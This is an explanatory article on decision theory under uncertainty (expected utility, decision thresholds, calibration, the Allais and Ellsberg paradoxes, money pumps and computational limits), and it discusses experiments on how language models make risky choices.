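# Do language models decide rationally under uncertainty, and why is it hard even for people?

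## What it means to decide rationally under uncertainty

Deciding rationally under uncertainty means combining what one believes with what one values to make a choice whose outcome is uncertain. Philosophers, economists and statisticians study how to combine the two in a field called decision theory, whose standard account is expected utility theory. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli sketched the idea in 1738, and John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage gave it its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s. The theory is about how people should choose, and psychologists have found many systematic ways in which people's actual choices depart from it.

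The same question now arises for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT. People consult them about decisions, and companies build them into software that carries out multi-step plans. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that nobody explicitly designed these models to maximise an expected payoff, and that nothing guarantees they behave like people either. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out how the models choose, and they need a clear definition of a good choice to make sense of the results.

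### Options, states and outcomes

A decision has three parts. The options are what the decision maker can do, the states are the facts that the decision maker neither controls nor knows, and each option together with each state produces an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella:

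| Option | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The probabilities express how likely the walker thinks each state is. The numbers beside the outcomes are utilities, which measure how much each outcome is worth to this walker. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has an expected utility of 5, so the walker should take it.

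The walker's choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. If the utilities were 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free, the order would stay the same, but leaving the umbrella would now have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Gambles offer a way to measure these differences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the traveller would just as soon have Bangkok for certain as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This scale applies only to that traveller and can't be compared with anyone else's. An assistant that chooses for someone needs that person's utilities, which it cannot look up.

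A good decision can turn out badly. Someone who carries an umbrella through a dry afternoon still chose well if the chance of rain was 0.6. A decision maker can also choose rationally without calculating expected utilities. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes using the theory to judge a choice from using it to guide one, and notes that people who estimate expected utilities badly might do better with a simple rule of thumb.

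Decision theorists also distinguish risk, where the decision maker knows the probabilities (as in roulette), from ambiguity, where the decision maker does not (as in starting a new business). Authors use these terms differently, but "uncertainty" commonly covers both.

### Utility is not money

Bernoulli's own example is a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected payoff is 10,000 ducats, yet he held that it would be sensible for a rich man to buy it for 9,000 but not for a pauper. An extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

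Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth. Someone who owns 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if they keep them. Buying the ticket gives them an even chance of ending up with 20,000 ducats (utility 141) or nothing (utility 0), an expected utility of about 71, so they should refuse. Someone who owns a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 without the ticket and an expected utility of about 1,000.5 with it, so they should buy. The two rightly choose differently even though they follow the same rule and have the same utility function.

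So avoiding risk is not irrational in itself. In the St. Petersburg game, an extreme case, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the puzzle in this form goes away if each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. A player whose utility is the logarithm of the prize should value the game at only $4. Theorists disagree about whether a utility function can account for every reasonable dislike of risk in this way.

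### When to act: the threshold rule

Many practical decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to treat a patient or block a payment. Acting when the event is absent is a false alarm, with a cost written cFP (for "false positive"). Not acting when the event is present is a miss, with a cost written cFN (for "false negative"). Each cost is the loss relative to the best choice in the same state, so a correct choice has zero cost.

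Let p be the probability that the event is real. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP, and holding back has an expected cost of p × cFN. Acting is at least as good when

(1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN,

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule: act when

p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for a student who may drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. If the chance of dropping out is 0.2, offering support has an expected cost of 80 and waiting has an expected cost of 200, so the university should offer support even though the student will most likely stay. If the chance is 0.05, the expected costs are 95 and 50, so it should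 wait.

The threshold for acting depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is r times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + r). Acting on whatever is "more likely than not" is therefore correct only when the two errors are equally bad. The same rule applies to the umbrella. With the first set of utilities, carrying it on a dry day loses 5 and lacking it in the rain also loses 5, so the threshold is 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of rain is high enough to justify carrying it. With the second set, the losses are 4 and 2, so the threshold rises to 0.67 and it is better to leave the umbrella at home.

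Unless we know how bad each possible mistake would be, we can't set a probability threshold for acting, and even a perfect probability isn't enough to decide. Someone who asks an assistant "should I?" without mentioning the stakes has left out information it needs to answer.

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds on the probability of disease for a doctor who can also order a test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the test is worth its risks.

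### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Evidence should move a probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

To continue the student example with invented figures, suppose that 5% of students drop out, and that 60% of those who drop out fail every course in their first semester, compared with 10% of those who stay. Among 1,000 students, 50 will drop out, of whom 30 fail everything, and 950 will stay, of whom 95 fail everything. Of the 125 students who fail everything, 30 drop out, so the probability for such a student is 30 / 125 = 0.24. The results raise the student's probability of dropping out from 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.091, to well above it, so the university should act.

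### Coherence, calibration and the Brier score

A set of probabilities can be good in two different ways. One is coherence, which means that the probabilities agree with one another. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and a dry day also 0.6 is incoherent, and someone can exploit this. Given these probabilities, the forecaster should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it does not. A forecaster who buys both pays $1.20 and collects $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

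A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. When it gives events a probability of 0.3, for example, about 30% of them happen. Checking calibration requires knowing the outcomes, whereas checking coherence requires only the forecaster's own answers. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can have either property without the other.

Probabilities can be coherent without being calibrated. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster announces every morning a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of a dry day. The two numbers add up to 1, so no Dutch book is possible, but 0.9 is far above the actual frequency of rain.

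The reverse case takes more arranging. Suppose that it rains on seven of ten Saturdays and on seven of ten Sundays, and that a forecaster answers as follows:

| Statement | Stated probability | Times made | Times true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on Saturday | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| Dry on Saturday | 0.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Rain on Sunday | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Dry on Sunday | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |

Suppose it rains on 7 of 10 Saturdays and 7 of 10 Sundays. A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.5 every Saturday, then gives rain 0.5 and dry weather 0.3 every Sunday. The 0.7 answers come true 7 times in 10, the 0.3 answers 3 times in 10, and the 0.5 answers 10 times in 20, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet the two probabilities add up to 1.2 every Saturday and 0.8 every Sunday, when they should add up to 1. The calibration figure hides this because it pools the 0.5 answers, which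 are too high for "dry on Saturday" and too low for "rain on Sunday", so the errors cancel out. A good calibration figure therefore depends on which answers the researcher grouped together.

Calibration is also a poor measure of how useful a forecast is. In the town with rain on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated but tells nobody anything new. The Brier score distinguishes this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. The forecaster who always says 0.3 scores 0.21. A calibrated forecaster who says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.09. The one who says 0.9 every day scores 0.57. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

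### Language models as subjects of experiments

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It builds an answer one piece at a time. A new session has no memory of previous ones unless the surrounding software supplies earlier text. Researchers can therefore ask a model related questions without its earlier answers affecting the later ones, which they can't ensure with human volunteers. Yamin and colleagues ask for a probability in one session, then present the same evidence and a decision to make in a new one, so that the model cannot simply copy its earlier answer.

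The software that runs a language model usually picks each piece of text by a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces come up, but users of commercial models often cannot see or set it. Ge and colleagues ask every model each question ten times, and Yamin and colleagues average five stated probabilities. Two figures can still differ by chance, so Yamin and colleagues first measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed and compare any shift with that variation.

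The experiments repeatedly use conversational models, which are tuned for dialogue and answer without extended working, and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Either kind can serve as an agent when software lets it take actions, such as running a search or placing an order, and returns the results.

A model can also play different roles, such as a cautious nurse in one prompt and a bond trader in the next, and there is no obvious reason why the two should agree. Andrews therefore suggests keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions and testing for coherence only within that role.

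### Three yardsticks

Studies of language models measure rationality against three different things, and often slide from one to another.

An agent is consistent with itself if its probabilities are coherent, its choices don't form a cycle (such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A), its choices stay the same when the options are reworded, and its actions follow from the probabilities it has just stated. This is easy to test because it needs no answer key. But as Andrews stresses, a perfectly consistent model may hold terrible beliefs and pursue terrible ends.

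Fit with the world can be measured by calibration, the Brier score and results such as money earned. It is closest to what a user wants, but measuring it is slower and noisier because outcomes take time and depend partly on luck.

Deciding the way people do matters if a model stands in for human survey respondents, but it isn't in itself a good thing in a model that gives advice, because people make mistakes.

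Psychologists have long applied the first two to human judgment, using Kenneth Hammond's terms, coherence and correspondence. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that authors have since used both words to mean different things. In people, the two abilities seem to be correlated to some extent. *How generalizable is good judgment?* found that "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, tied with or beat other participants on tests of coherence. This may or may not hold for language models.

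A model's answer can resemble a person's and still be inconsistent with its other answers, as an experiment with the St. Petersburg game shows. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play. With some randomness in the answers, 26 named a finite price, and the median was $10, much as people might answer. The researchers then cut the game off after 20 tosses, which removed the largest prizes and lowered the expected payoff to $21. In this version, 26 models bid in line with the expected payoff. Many of them must therefore have offered more for the shortened game than for the full one, even though the shortened game is worse, and no utility function that increases with money can justify that.

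Huang and colleagues call a bid that tracks the expected payoff "computationally rational", a label that can mislead because it equates utility with money. Ge and colleagues compare models with 360 human participants and with an imaginary agent that maximises expected payoff and is indifferent to risk, so their second comparison also equates the two. They chose gambles that bring out human departures from the theory. On these gambles, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the agent's, so a model could hardly match both. A low score against the agent may result from confused reasoning or from the kind of caution that Bernoulli thought sensible in a pauper.

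## Theorems on consistent choice, and where theorists reject them

People can value outcomes however they like under expected utility theory, so a single choice rarely violates it, but some combinations of choices do. Several mathematicians worked out which ones by proving what follows from simple conditions on a person's preferences.

### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between gambles with known probabilities. They set out four conditions, or axioms:

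- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which one the person prefers. Someone who prefers a trip to Rome to a trip to Oslo should also prefer a coin toss between Rome and a toaster to a coin toss between Oslo and a toaster.

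Continuity may hold even when C is death, though it can look wrong in that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who would say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except that its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

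The traveller who likes Bangkok exactly as much as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (and otherwise Amsterdam) shows how the proof works. Suppose this traveller must choose between a 0.5 chance of Bangkok and a 0.4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise in both cases. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery, so the first gamble amounts to a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of Cardiff, and the traveller should take the second. Any gamble can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility. The theorem is about the pattern of someone's preferences, whatever mental process produces them.

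### Savage: probabilities from choices

The probabilities on a roulette wheel are known, but a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to judge how likely good weather is. Leonard Savage extended the theorem to such cases in 1954. He described each option by its outcome in each possible state of the world, and showed that six axioms on preferences between options imply a unique probability for every event and a utility function like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility with those probabilities.

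Choices can reveal beliefs. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. One of Savage's axioms requires this preference to stay the same when the prize changes. Another, the sure-thing principle, is the counterpart of independence. Under this principle, someone choosing between two options should ignore the states in which both have the same outcome.

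The theorem needs strong assumptions. The person must rank even impossible options, such as one that leads to a wet stroll whether or not it rains. The choice must also not affect how likely each state is. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't treat "I live to 90" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely.

### De Finetti: which probabilities allow a sure loss

Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probabilities as the prices at which they would buy or sell $1 tickets like those in the rain example. The prices are coherent if they obey three rules: no price is negative, a ticket on an event that is sure to happen costs $1, and a ticket that pays if either of two events happens, when both can't, costs the sum of the prices of a ticket on each.

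Suppose a football fan gives a home win a probability of 0.3, a draw 0.3, and "home win or draw" 0.5. A ticket on each outcome pays $1 if that outcome happens. At the fan's prices, a bookmaker sells the fan the first two tickets for 60 cents in total and buys the third from the fan for 50 cents. After a home win or a draw, the fan collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. After an away win, no ticket pays. The fan loses 10 cents in every case. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can construct one against any prices that break the rules of probability. Prices that obey the rules allow no Dutch book, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Researchers can therefore use the size of the guaranteed loss to measure how incoherent a language model's probabilities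 are.

The fan could refuse to bet. And if the bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, the fan would be certain to gain 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". The possible loss alone is therefore a weak reason for coherence. A better reason is that the fan has priced the same thing at both 60 cents and 50 cents.

Coherence can also be too strict a standard, because it requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth, even one that nobody has yet recognised. Someone who sensibly gives an unproved conjecture a probability of 0.5 is incoherent if the conjecture is true.

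### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence in 1953 with two choices that many people make in a way the theorem forbids. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
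| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people offered A or B choose B, which guarantees $2,400. Many of the same people choose C over D, because they will probably win nothing either way and the larger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance of winning.

No utility function u can produce both choices. Preferring B to A means that

u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400),

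and subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500).

Preferring C to D means that

0.67 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400) + 0.66 u(0),

and subtracting 0.66 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.01 u(0) + 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

The two results contradict each other whatever values u takes, so an ordinary dislike of risk, of the kind Bernoulli described, can't explain both choices. A dislike strong enough to favour B over A also favours D over C.

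### The Ellsberg paradox

Daniel Ellsberg's paradox concerns beliefs. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

There are only two possible results, $100 and nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility and likes money will pick the bet they think is more likely to win. Let R, B and Y be the person's probabilities for the three colours. Choosing red over black means R > B. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" means B + Y > R + Y, and therefore B > R, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

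The common choices appeal to people because the chances are known to be exactly 1/3 for red and exactly 2/3 for "black or yellow". People who choose this way are avoiding ambiguity, and neither Savage's theory nor von Neumann and Morgenstern's accounts for this avoidance.

### Are the choices mistakes?

Savage thought so. He first made the common Allais choices himself, but changed his mind about the second pair after laying the gambles out by ticket number. If one of tickets 35–100 comes up, A and B pay the same amount, and so do C and D. On the other 34 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. It is hard to see why a prize shared by both gambles in a pair should reverse the preference between them.

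One answer is that winning nothing from A is worse than winning nothing from C, because someone who took A turned down a certain $2,400 and may bitterly regret it. The philosopher John Broome suggests that, if this difference rationally matters, the two results should count as different outcomes. The u(0) in the first pair of inequalities is then a different quantity from the u(0) in the second, and the contradiction disappears.

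However, if outcomes are described finely enough, any combination of choices can count as consistent, and the theory rules out nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. Whether the common Allais choices are mistakes then depends partly on whether regret is a good reason to choose differently.

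### Giving up independence

Other theorists keep the outcomes as they are and reject independence. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a person values a gamble by taking the utility of its worst prize and adding the gain in utility from each prize to the next better one. Each gain is weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that better prize or one at least as good. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is smaller than p, so the worse outcomes count for more.

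For example, suppose that r(p) is p to the power 1.25 and that utility equals the prize in dollars:

- A is worth 2,400 × r(0.99) + 100 × r(0.33) = 2,395.
- B is worth 2,400.
- C is worth 2,500 × r(0.33) = 625.
- D is worth 2,400 × r(0.34) = 623.

This person makes the common choices, B and C. Going from a 99% chance to certainty adds 0.0125 to the weight, while going from 33% to 34% adds 0.0095. Buchak holds that a rational person may care about the overall spread of a gamble in this way. On this view, an agent's choices depend on their attitude to risk as well as their beliefs and utilities.

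Risk weighting doesn't explain the Ellsberg choices, because it still uses a single probability for each colour and gives the likelier bet the larger weight.

### Caution when probabilities are unknown

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who cannot settle on one probability. Such a person considers every probability that seems possible, works out the lowest expected utility each option could have, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. This is the maxmin rule. If the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, the chances of winning are as follows:

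| Bet | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maxmin ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as many people do. But it ignores how well an option might turn out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "arguably much too cautious". A milder rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values. With equal weights, the bets in each pair are tied. Black, for example, scores 1/3, halfway between 0 and 2/3, which is the same as red. Any weight above one half on the lowest value produces the Ellsberg choices, so they require only moderate pessimism.

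### Options that cannot be ranked

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it requires a person to be able to compare any two options. Someone may have no answer when asked whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, and it is not obvious that a rational person must have one. In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that without completeness there can still be a utility function that agrees with every preference the person does have, but a higher number no longer implies a preference.

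Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. For example, a person may be unable to choose between a job as a lawyer and a job as a musician. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should make them prefer that job, but often it doesn't. Ruth Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Such choices are hard even for someone who knows all the facts, and an AI agent acting for such a person can face them too.

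*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the conditions under which arguments like the one about the raise reveal incomplete preferences. Its conclusion is that these arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice. One way to choose in such cases is to use several utility functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the jobs. The person should reject an option only if another scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. Both jobs pass this test, but the lawyer's job without the raise fails it when the same job with the raise is available.

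### Money pumps

The main argument for obeying the axioms is that people who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson illustrates this with an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. The academic holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean swaps it for the assistant post, then for the associate post, then for the full professorship again, charging $20 each time. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

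An academic who sees the whole series coming could stop early, but a different set of offers would still get money from them. The dean first asks for $20 to let the academic keep the full professorship with no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap it for the associate post for free, and if they refuse that too, for the assistant post for free. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take the assistant post. At the middle offer, they would therefore take the associate post to avoid ending up with the assistant one. Refusing to pay thus leads to the associate post. The academic prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20, so they pay, although they could have kept it for free by turning down all three offers.

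A similar scheme works against many people who make the Allais choices. Suppose someone prefers C to D, and also prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. They hold C, and a dealer offers to leave it alone for $1. If they refuse, the dealer will wait to learn whether the ticket is among the first 34. If it is, C has become a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and the dealer will offer to swap it for $2,400. The person knows they would accept, which would turn C into D. If their preference for C over D is strong enough, they pay the dollar to prevent this. Gustafsson constructs a longer scheme that needs only the two common Allais choices, and it also works against the Ellsberg choices.

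People who reject independence have two main replies. The first is that a person can plan to refuse to pay and then refuse the swap, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that when the swap is offered, the person prefers to take it, and acting against one's preference is irrational. If making the plan changes the preference, that suggests something was wrong with the original preference. Another problem is that the academic could use the same reply to defend cyclic preferences.

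The second reply is to accept that the person in the Allais scheme will pay to avoid learning something and then acting on it. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this, because the value of free information is never negative for them. Buchak argues that paying to avoid evidence can be rational for someone who is averse to risk. Theorists who find that unacceptable have a reason to keep the independence axiom.

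Money pumps are harder to build against people with incomplete preferences. Someone holding the lawyer's job with the raise could swap it for the musician's job, then swap that for the lawyer's job without the raise. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet the person ends up worse off than at the start. But they don't have to make both swaps, and they can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Gustafsson replies that past refusals shouldn't matter once those options are gone, and designs a scheme in which the person has to pay. His argument rests on ten listed assumptions, including the one about past refusals.

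*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial assumption is probably false. This matters for ethics and economics, and also for AI safety, where some writers have used these arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. That prediction is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Even Gustafsson has no full money pump for continuity, only a scheme in which the person pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds.

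### What a choice can prove

The theorems place almost no limits on what a person believes or values. A forecaster who announces a 0.9 chance of rain every morning can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and so can someone who prefers losing money to winning it.

For the same reason, a single choice seldom proves irrationality. In the Allais problem, a person whose utility is proportional to the prize chooses A and C. A person whose utility is the square root of the prize chooses B and D, because 0.34 × √2,400 is about 16.7 and 0.33 × √2,500 is 16.5. Both people are consistent, so choosing B alone or C alone doesn't reveal an error. Similarly, betting on red rather than black is reasonable for anyone who suspects that the urn holds few black balls. The clearest exceptions are choices that are worse in every state than an available alternative, such as paying for something that is also offered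 for free.

Researchers who want to detect inconsistency therefore need to ask linked questions more than once. A subject who picks at random will choose B and C a quarter of the time, and A and D another quarter. Choosing A and D is just as inconsistent, but a preference for certainty would not explain it. If B and C turn up together much more often than A and D, the subject is probably responding to the certain prize, not just answering at random.

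## Why good decisions are hard to compute for any reasoner

Savage's axioms describe a consistent ranking of all the options, but someone still has to work out which option comes first. This takes a few multiplications for the umbrella decision, but for larger decisions it can take more steps than any person or computer could finish.

### How fast the work grows

The choice about the umbrella depends on one yes-or-no fact, so there are two states. Ten such facts give 2^10 = 1,024 states, twenty give over a million, and thirty give over a billion. Someone opening a restaurant could easily name thirty such facts, such as whether the landlord will renew the lease and whether a rival will open next door.

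The work also grows when one decision follows another. Suppose a doctor sees a patient on five days. Each day the doctor either treats or waits, and before the next visit a test comes back positive or negative. A complete plan covers every possible run of results, so it contains one choice for the first day, two for the second (one for each result), and then 4, 8 and 16 for the remaining days. That makes 31 choices with two possibilities each, so there are 2^31 plans, or about 2.1 billion. A sixth day raises the number to about 9 quintillion.

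Working backwards is quicker than comparing the plans one by one. The doctor starts with the last day, finds the best action after each possible history of treatments and results, and then does the same for each earlier day. The five days have only 341 such histories, but each extra day has four times as many as the day before, so a 20-day plan has about 367 billion in total.

A problem with many possibilities isn't necessarily hard, because a better method may skip most of them. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies whether any method could solve a problem fast. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

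### What complexity theory proves

A Bayesian network is a diagram showing which uncertain facts directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each fact. A single table covering every combination of ten yes-or-no facts needs 1,023 separate probabilities, but a Bayesian network needs at most 40 if each fact depends directly on at most two others.

Using the network can still take a long time. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard. NP is a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku puzzles of any size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. According to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, exact calculation takes exponential time in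 the worst case when the type of network is unrestricted.

Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each yes-or-no unknown in the puzzle becomes a fair coin, and another fact is true if and only if the coins satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The probability of that fact is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate it quickly could also solve such puzzles quickly.

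For plans with several steps, the difficulty depends on what the decision maker can see. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied problems in which each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. If the decision maker always sees the current state, the history doesn't matter, and working backwards is fast relative to the number of states, though that number may be enormous. If the state is partly hidden, like the patient's illness, planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Such problems are at least as hard as any in NP and probably harder. Even with unlimited time to prepare, the decision maker probably couldn't follow the best plan quickly once events were under way. An AI agent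 that can search or ask questions before acting faces this type of problem.

The problem remains hard even if we accept a slightly worse plan. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, a fast method that guarantees a fixed share of the best possible result, such as half, is unlikely to exist or impossible. Considering only plans with a short description helps somewhat, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that it is still hard to find the best of these plans, or even to calculate the expected reward of a single one.

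These results all concern the worst case, so most ordinary problems may still be easy because they are small or have a convenient structure. For example, exact calculation is fast in a network where each fact has at most one direct cause. The results also don't excuse a wrong choice between two simple gambles, which takes only a few multiplications to get right, although some experiments suggest that complexity contributes to people's errors even there. The results apply to every reasoner that works by computation, including any language model, however well trained.

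### Settling for good enough

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of classical theory in complex situations. He suggested that they often take the first option they find that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In his example, a person selling a house considers $15,000 an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

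A seller can be right to accept $16,000 even though $25,000 would be better, because offers may arrive one at a time and waiting has a cost. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, earlier buyers remain interested, and each further offer costs the seller $1,250 in delay. If the best offer so far is $15,000, the next one has a 1/2 chance of being higher, by $2,500 on average. Waiting for it therefore gains the seller $1,250 on average, which equals the cost of the delay. The seller should wait if the best offer so far is below $15,000 and sell if it is above, so in this case satisficing is also the best possible strategy.

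To make this calculation, the seller must know the range of offers and the cost of delay, and a real seller may know neither. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to cope. One is to simplify the problem enough to calculate the best answer, though that answer is best only in the simplified world. The other is to keep more of the real world's detail and accept a good enough answer.

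Chess players also consider only some of the possible lines of play. Simon estimated that there are about 10^24 legal sequences of eight moves by each side from the middle of a game. In two positions he tried, looking only for clearly winning lines left fewer than 100 sequences to examine. This makes the game playable, but it doesn't guarantee the best move.

### The best program for a limited machine

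Satisficing doesn't specify which shortcuts are good. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed calling an agent "bounded optimal" if no other program its machine could run would achieve a higher expected utility in the situations it is likely to face. They chose this standard because calculating takes time, so no real machine can always take the action with the highest expected utility outside trivial settings. A program that eventually finds the right answer isn't much better, since in chess it might take 10^50 times too long.

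One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail and must act on each letter before the next one arrives. In a related example, they give three procedures with different running times. A procedure's quality is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The last two columns compare a deadline known to be at 10 seconds with one that is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds:

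| Procedure | Running time | Quality | Value with known deadline | Value with random deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

With the known deadline, the machine should run the slow procedure. With the random deadline, the slow procedure has only a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so the medium procedure is better. Running the fast procedure first as a precaution doesn't help, because it delays the medium one, and the combination is again worth 0.25.

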